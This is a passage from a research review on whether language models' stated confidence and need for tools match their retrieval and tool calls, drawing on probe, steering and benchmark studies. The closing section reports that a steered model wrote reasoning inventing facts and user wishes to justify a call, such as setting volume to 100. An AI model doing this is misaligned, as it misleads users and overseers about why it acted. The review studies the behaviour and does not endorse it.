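| None | 57.4 / 33.4 | 15.2 / 34.6 | 6.6 / 16.6 |
| Keyword search | 42.4 / 28.4 | 28.2 / 34.2 | 32.8 / 23.0 |
| Search by meaning | 26.6 / 39.4 | 12.6 / 43.6 | 24.8 / 33.4 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 7.4 / 32.2 | 4.2 / 34.4 | 5.2 / 33.4 |

The last row is the most worrying for a retrieval system. The documents ChatGPT wrote itself gave it no new information, and it answered slightly fewer questions correctly with them than with nothing. Yet it gave up on only 7.4% of questions, down from 57.4%. On HotpotQA, which requires several facts per question, the rate fell from 78.4% to 11.2%, while accuracy rose from 20.8% to 26.4%. Fluent text on the right subject made the model far more willing to answer, with little or no change in how often it was right. A confidently written but unsupported web page could have the same effect and make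 the system stop searching too early.

Supplying documents sometimes made models give up more often. GPT-4 gave up nearly twice as often with keyword search results as with no documents, although its accuracy was almost the same. Poor passages may have made it focus on what was missing. Llama 2 gave up almost four times as often with documents from the search by meaning, even though it got twice as many questions right. When a prompt includes documents, a model's decision to answer may depend on whether they contain the answer, and not on what the model could recall without them.

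Ren and colleagues conclude that retrieval improves models' awareness of what they know. Their percentages can be used to check this, because they show how many answers were right and wrong when a model gave up and when it didn't. For ChatGPT, documents from the search by meaning raised the MCC between giving up and failing from 0.17 to 0.26 on Natural Questions and from 0.14 to 0.32 on HotpotQA, but barely changed it on TriviaQA. For GPT-4, the MCC rose from 0.15 to 0.23 on TriviaQA but fell slightly on the other two datasets. Retrieval gave more help to ChatGPT, the weaker of the two at judging when it would fail, and every MCC stayed below 0.33.

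The same caution applies to judgements made after answering. Without documents, ChatGPT judged 84.4% of its answers on Natural Questions correct when 33.4% were. With documents from the search by meaning, it was less overconfident, judging 68.8% correct when 39.4% were. The share of Llama 2's judgements that were accurate rose from 46.7% to 73.1% with documents, but it then judged only 5.2% of its answers correct, and judging every answer wrong would have been accurate about two thirds of the time.

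All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, but the failures caused by the documents themselves depend less on the particular model. On TriviaQA, documents from the semantic search lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 69.0%. Ren and colleagues read the answers that retrieval had made wrong and found that, in many of them, the model had copied wrong content from a document.

### Confidence stated before the search

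Retrieved text still lowers newer models' accuracy in some cases. In tests that Sah and colleagues ran in July 2026, always retrieving lowered the average score in 3 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. These were Gemini 3.5 Flash on TriviaQA and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and Claude Sonnet 5 on TriviaQA. The drops were small, between 0.007 and 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sah and colleagues asked each model for its confidence before retrieving any passages, so the rating could not reflect the passages' content. Retrieval improved the answer on 35.4% of questions, and low confidence identified those questions with an AUROC of 0.628. For single models, the AUROC ranged from 0.588 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.633 for GPT-5.5. Stated confidence was far too high. GPT-5.5's confidence averaged 0.849, but only 36.4% of its answers exactly matched the reference. Exact matching does reject some correct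 answers that are worded differently.

The best threshold on the development questions was 1.0 for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the system searched unless the model reported complete certainty. GPT-5.5 rarely did, so the system searched for at least 95.8% of the questions in every dataset. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the system skipped 81% of the searches on TriviaQA and scored 0.765, compared with 0.742 for always retrieving.

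A system could ask the model for its confidence again after retrieving passages, and keep the first answer if the new text looks unhelpful. Choosing the better of the two answers for each question would have raised the average score from 0.467 with constant retrieval to 0.523, though part of that gain is luck, as with Wu and colleagues' hindsight optimum. Using the confidence stated before retrieval to decide when to retrieve scored 0.483. Ren and colleagues' results suggest a useful control for testing the second confidence rating, which is to give the model a fluent passage that adds no information and check that its confidence doesn't change.

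## Whether a stated need matches the model's calls

In many deployed systems, the developer gives the model a task and tools without asking whether it needs a tool, and the model either starts a call or answers. An accurate yes/no answer about need would be informative about such a system only if it predicted whether the model calls a tool when given the task.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether two Qwen3 and two Llama models called a tool when they needed one. Each model received 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and the 817 TruthfulQA questions with a search tool. The researchers judged need by the model's own failures in ten attempts without the tool. The calls disagreed with need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

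The table gives this mismatch for each model. The other columns follow from the researchers' counts.

| Model and task | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch | Mismatch if it never called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 75.8% | 44.6% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 30.3% | 15.2% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 25.8% | 14.1% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
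| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 25.2% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 32.1% | 17.9% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 40.2% | 33.7% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 43.0% | 20.7% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 26.1% | 17.5% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

Every model called the tool more often when it needed the tool, except Llama-3.2-3B on arithmetic. But the link between need and calling was so weak that never calling would have produced fewer mismatches in every row except Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic. This comparison counts a wasted call the same as a missed one, so the models would do better in it if missed calls counted more.

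The same model can call a tool too often on one task and too rarely on the other. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made about eleven unneeded calculator calls for every needed one it missed, but on TruthfulQA it missed 146 needed searches and made 108 unneeded ones. Qwen3-4B did the reverse, with more missed calls than unneeded ones on arithmetic and more unneeded than missed on TruthfulQA. A general instruction to use tools less might therefore improve Qwen3-8B's use of the calculator but worsen its use of search.

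### Stated need and calls in separate runs

Wu and colleagues asked models whether they needed help, without mentioning tools, and recorded their tool calls in a separate run. The match between the two varied by model. When describing people, places and things, GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched for subjects it had reported needing help with. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched for subjects it had reported needing no help with. Llama-3.2-3B searched for practically every subject, so its answers about need could not have predicted its calls.

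A model can also indicate that it lacks an answer without searching for one. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested commercial models with their makers' search tools on 200 questions about news from November 2025 and 200 about well-known facts. Each question had a "not enough information" option. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of the 191 news questions with usable results, and got 38 of those right. On 90 of the other 152, it chose "not enough information" although it could have searched.

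Part of this may come from the prompt, which told Mistral Small to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini, which never received that instruction because of an error in the test software, searched on over 90% of the news questions.

### How asking first changes the calls

When Cheng and colleagues asked each model whether it needed a tool before telling it to answer the request, many of its choices about whether to call one changed. The table shows how often the model's next step contradicted its yes or no, and how often that step differed from what the model had done without the question.

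| Model | Arithmetic, contradicted | Arithmetic, changed | TruthfulQA, contradicted | TruthfulQA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.1% | 49.3% | 13.3% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.9% | 29.6% | 36.4% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.6% | 29.2% | 9.7% | 27.1% |

In most rows, the models largely acted in line with their answers, probably because a search would be an unlikely continuation right after "no".

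Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how much seeing its first answer makes a model keep that answer. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and chose again. It changed its choice 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". When the answer was visible and the advice did not oppose it, the model never changed its choice.

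The same replacement would improve the tool experiment, because some of the changed calls may come from the extra question rather than the model's reply to it. Hiding the reply would separate the two effects. Commitment can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-4B contradicted its own answer on more than a third of the TruthfulQA questions.

This limits what benchmarks such as Metatool and MeCa can measure, because they only ask the model whether it needs a tool. They fairly test a system that asks the same question and then has its software make or block the call. But the question alone changed between 18% and 49% of the choices, so they are a poor guide to a model that receives the task and the tools directly, and a benchmark for such a model has to record its calls.

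### A probe for need and a probe for the call

To find out where the mismatch arises, Cheng and colleagues trained two linear probes on the same hidden states. One predicts whether the model needs the tool, and the other predicts whether the model will call it. They trained the probes on 70% of the queries and tested them on the rest, at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the query.

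The call was easier to predict than the need. In Llama-3.1-70B, the call probe reached an MCC of 0.4 at 395 of the 400 combinations of layer and token on arithmetic, compared with 345 for the need probe. On TruthfulQA, the call probe reached it at 361 combinations and the need probe at 158.

Each probe has a list of weights, which defines a direction in the space of hidden states. The researchers compared the two directions by their cosine similarity:

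cos(w_need, w_call) = (w_need · w_call) / (|w_need| |w_call|)

A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. In the Qwen models, the directions were fairly similar in some middle layers on arithmetic. At the last token in the late layers, the similarity was close to zero in all the models. In Llama-3.1-70B's final layer, it was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

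The last token of the prompt matters because the model computes the first token of its reply from that token's final hidden state. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the need for a tool but don't call one, and they name this a knowing-doing gap. Sun and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from a probe that still predicted need when the model had almost stopped calling tools.

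For each query, Cheng and colleagues also compared the true need, the need probe's prediction and the model's call. In most mismatches, the probe was right and the call was wrong. The probe was nearly certain on many of these queries, so doubtful cases alone don't explain the mismatches.

### Objections to the knowing-doing gap

The tracing result follows largely from the probe's accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues made Qwen3-8B follow the need probe on arithmetic, 9.4% of its choices were wrong, so the probe was wrong on 9.4% of the test problems. The model's own choices were wrong on 41.6%. On at least 32.2% of the problems, then, the probe was right and the model's call was wrong. The same would be true of any equally accurate predictor, even a program that only counted the digits in each problem. The result shows that need is predictable, but not that the model holds a belief and fails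 to act on it.

The angle between the probes is also weak evidence. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the need probe has weights (1, 0), and the call probe has weights (0, 1). The probes' directions are orthogonal, but if the two numbers are always equal, as in (2, 2), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two probes' scores match on every query.

A better measure takes account of how the hidden states vary:

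similarity = (w_needᵀ Σ w_call) / (√(w_needᵀ Σ w_need) √(w_callᵀ Σ w_call))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the example it is 1, although the cosine is 0.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested both measures on probes for other properties, such as whether a statement is true. It used each measure to predict how well a probe trained on one dataset would rank examples from another. The weighted measure explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC under every condition, while the plain cosine explained between 6% and 72%.

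A probe's weights may not point along the difference between the two groups it separates, because some of the weights only cancel noise. In 150 probes from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the weights were far from the difference between the groups' average hidden states. Probes for different properties also commonly have nearly orthogonal weights. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average similarity below 0.06 between probes for six other properties in each of five models.

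The call counts are therefore better evidence than the angles that need and calls were only weakly related, because the counts measure that relationship directly.

The need probe shows only a correlation, so it can't establish whether the need signal influences the call. Cheng and colleagues tested the call probe's direction by adding it to or subtracting it from the hidden states, which corrected 94.5% to 100% of the wrong choices on arithmetic and 66.2% to 99.1% on TruthfulQA. They did not do the same with the need direction, because no output shows what a model believes about its need. But if doing so had changed the calls, that would have suggested that the need signal feeds into the decision.

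*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found evidence of such an influence on a related decision, whether to answer. Changing models' internal confidence changed how often they declined to answer, and the change in confidence accounted for about two thirds of the effect.

### Forcing or blocking the call

Even if the model doesn't act on the need signal, software can use it to force or block calls. The table shows how much the mismatch fell when Cheng and colleagues used the need probe to control calls.

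| Model and task | Mismatch before | Mismatch after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% |

The correction was smaller on factual questions, where need is harder to predict. It still did better there than never searching, which would have been the wrong choice on about 26% of the questions for Qwen3-8B and 28% for Llama-3.1-8B. A forced call improves the final answer only if the model writes a valid request and uses the result well.

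### What else pushes a model towards a call

Much of a model's tendency to call tools can come from the prompt rather than from need. Gong and colleagues removed parts of Qwen3-8B's prompt and measured the call-token probability on coding requests. The average probability was above 0.99 when the prompt contained only the instructions for formatting a call, even for requests to discuss or analyse the task. It was below one in a million when the prompt contained the model's role and the tool description but no format instructions.

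The tool description made the model more sensitive to the wording of the request. With the role and format instructions but no description, the probability was 0.95 for neutral requests and 0.41 for requests to discuss or analyse. Adding the description lowered the 0.41 to 0.004.

The researchers also found a direction in the model's hidden state at layer 24 that controls whether it calls the tool. Adding this direction made the model call the tool on every held-out request to discuss or analyse, and subtracting it stopped every call on requests such as those to write. In long conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding the same direction triggered calls at 70.0% of the points where the model would otherwise have replied in text. The researchers found similar directions in six other models.

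This may explain why a stated need and a call can differ. To answer a yes/no question, the model has to judge whether it needs the tool, while the formatting instructions in a task prompt make a call likely once the prompt also contains a suitable task. Qwen3-8B made no calls when the message was empty or the question was unrelated. But Gong and colleagues did not test whether the calls were needed, so their results don't show how much of the mismatch the prompt causes.

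### Evidence that calls track difficulty

The link between calls and difficulty was clearer in other experiments. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (Shakya, Hartl and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B could search a collection of mathematical texts while it worked through 500 competition problems. It searched on 14.0% of the easiest problems, and the rate rose with each level of difficulty, reaching 60.4% on the hardest.

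The model solved 63.7% of the problems on which it did not search. Shakya and colleagues compare this with the 44.2% that the same model solved without a search tool, but that figure covers all the problems, including the harder ones on which it chose to search. They also report that searching corrected 25 wrong answers and spoiled 25 right ones. This implies a fairer comparison, in which the model without the tool solved about 30% of the problems in the searched group and 53% of the rest. So the model did tend to search on harder problems, although searching brought no net gain on them.

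Cheng and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and found that its calls were only weakly related to need. Timing may explain some of the difference between this result and that of Shakya and colleagues, whose experiment let the model start a search partway through its reasoning, after it had difficulty.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast separated easy questions from news even more sharply in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, searching on only 1% of the well-known facts. But they were partly responding to the wording of the questions. A cue such as a year or the word "recent" appeared in 58% of the news questions, compared with 1 of the 200 others. On news questions without such a cue, their scores for searching when needed dropped from about 0.84 to 0.57 or 0.58, on a scale from −1 to 1.

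Tracking difficulty is also not enough for a model to decide well when to ask for help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) let seven open models either answer 2,291 multiple-choice questions or consult an expert of stated accuracy. All seven asked for help more often on questions where their measured confidence was lower. But they still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials when asking lost them 1.5 points and a right answer earned only 1, even though a wrong answer of their own would have scored higher than asking.

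The expert's stated accuracy also had little effect on how often the models asked for help. When asking carried no penalty, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the rate of asking by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points, whereas maximising the expected score would have raised it by 42.0 to 72.4 points. A developer who wants calls to reflect a tool's price and quality should therefore apply the cost rule in software.

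A model's stated confidence can still predict what it does, at least when it decides whether to stand by an answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In all eight combinations of model and dataset, confidence on a labelled scale predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. Stating low confidence is much more like declining to answer than like calling a tool, so what a model states may predict its tool calls less well.

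### Calls decided before the written reasoning

Reasoning models often write about whether they need a tool before calling one, which is another kind of stated need. But the decision may come before this reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted tool calls from the hidden state just before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks.

They then added or subtracted the average difference between the hidden states that preceded calls and those that did not. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of the models' choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the difference was added or subtracted. Doing the same with a direction taken from an unrelated true/false task reversed none.

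The written reasoning often justified the new choice. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it could not play music. With the added direction, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Two language models judged the changed replies, and they gave the same description to 58 of the calls that the researchers had induced in Qwen3-4B on one benchmark. In 53 of these, they judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.
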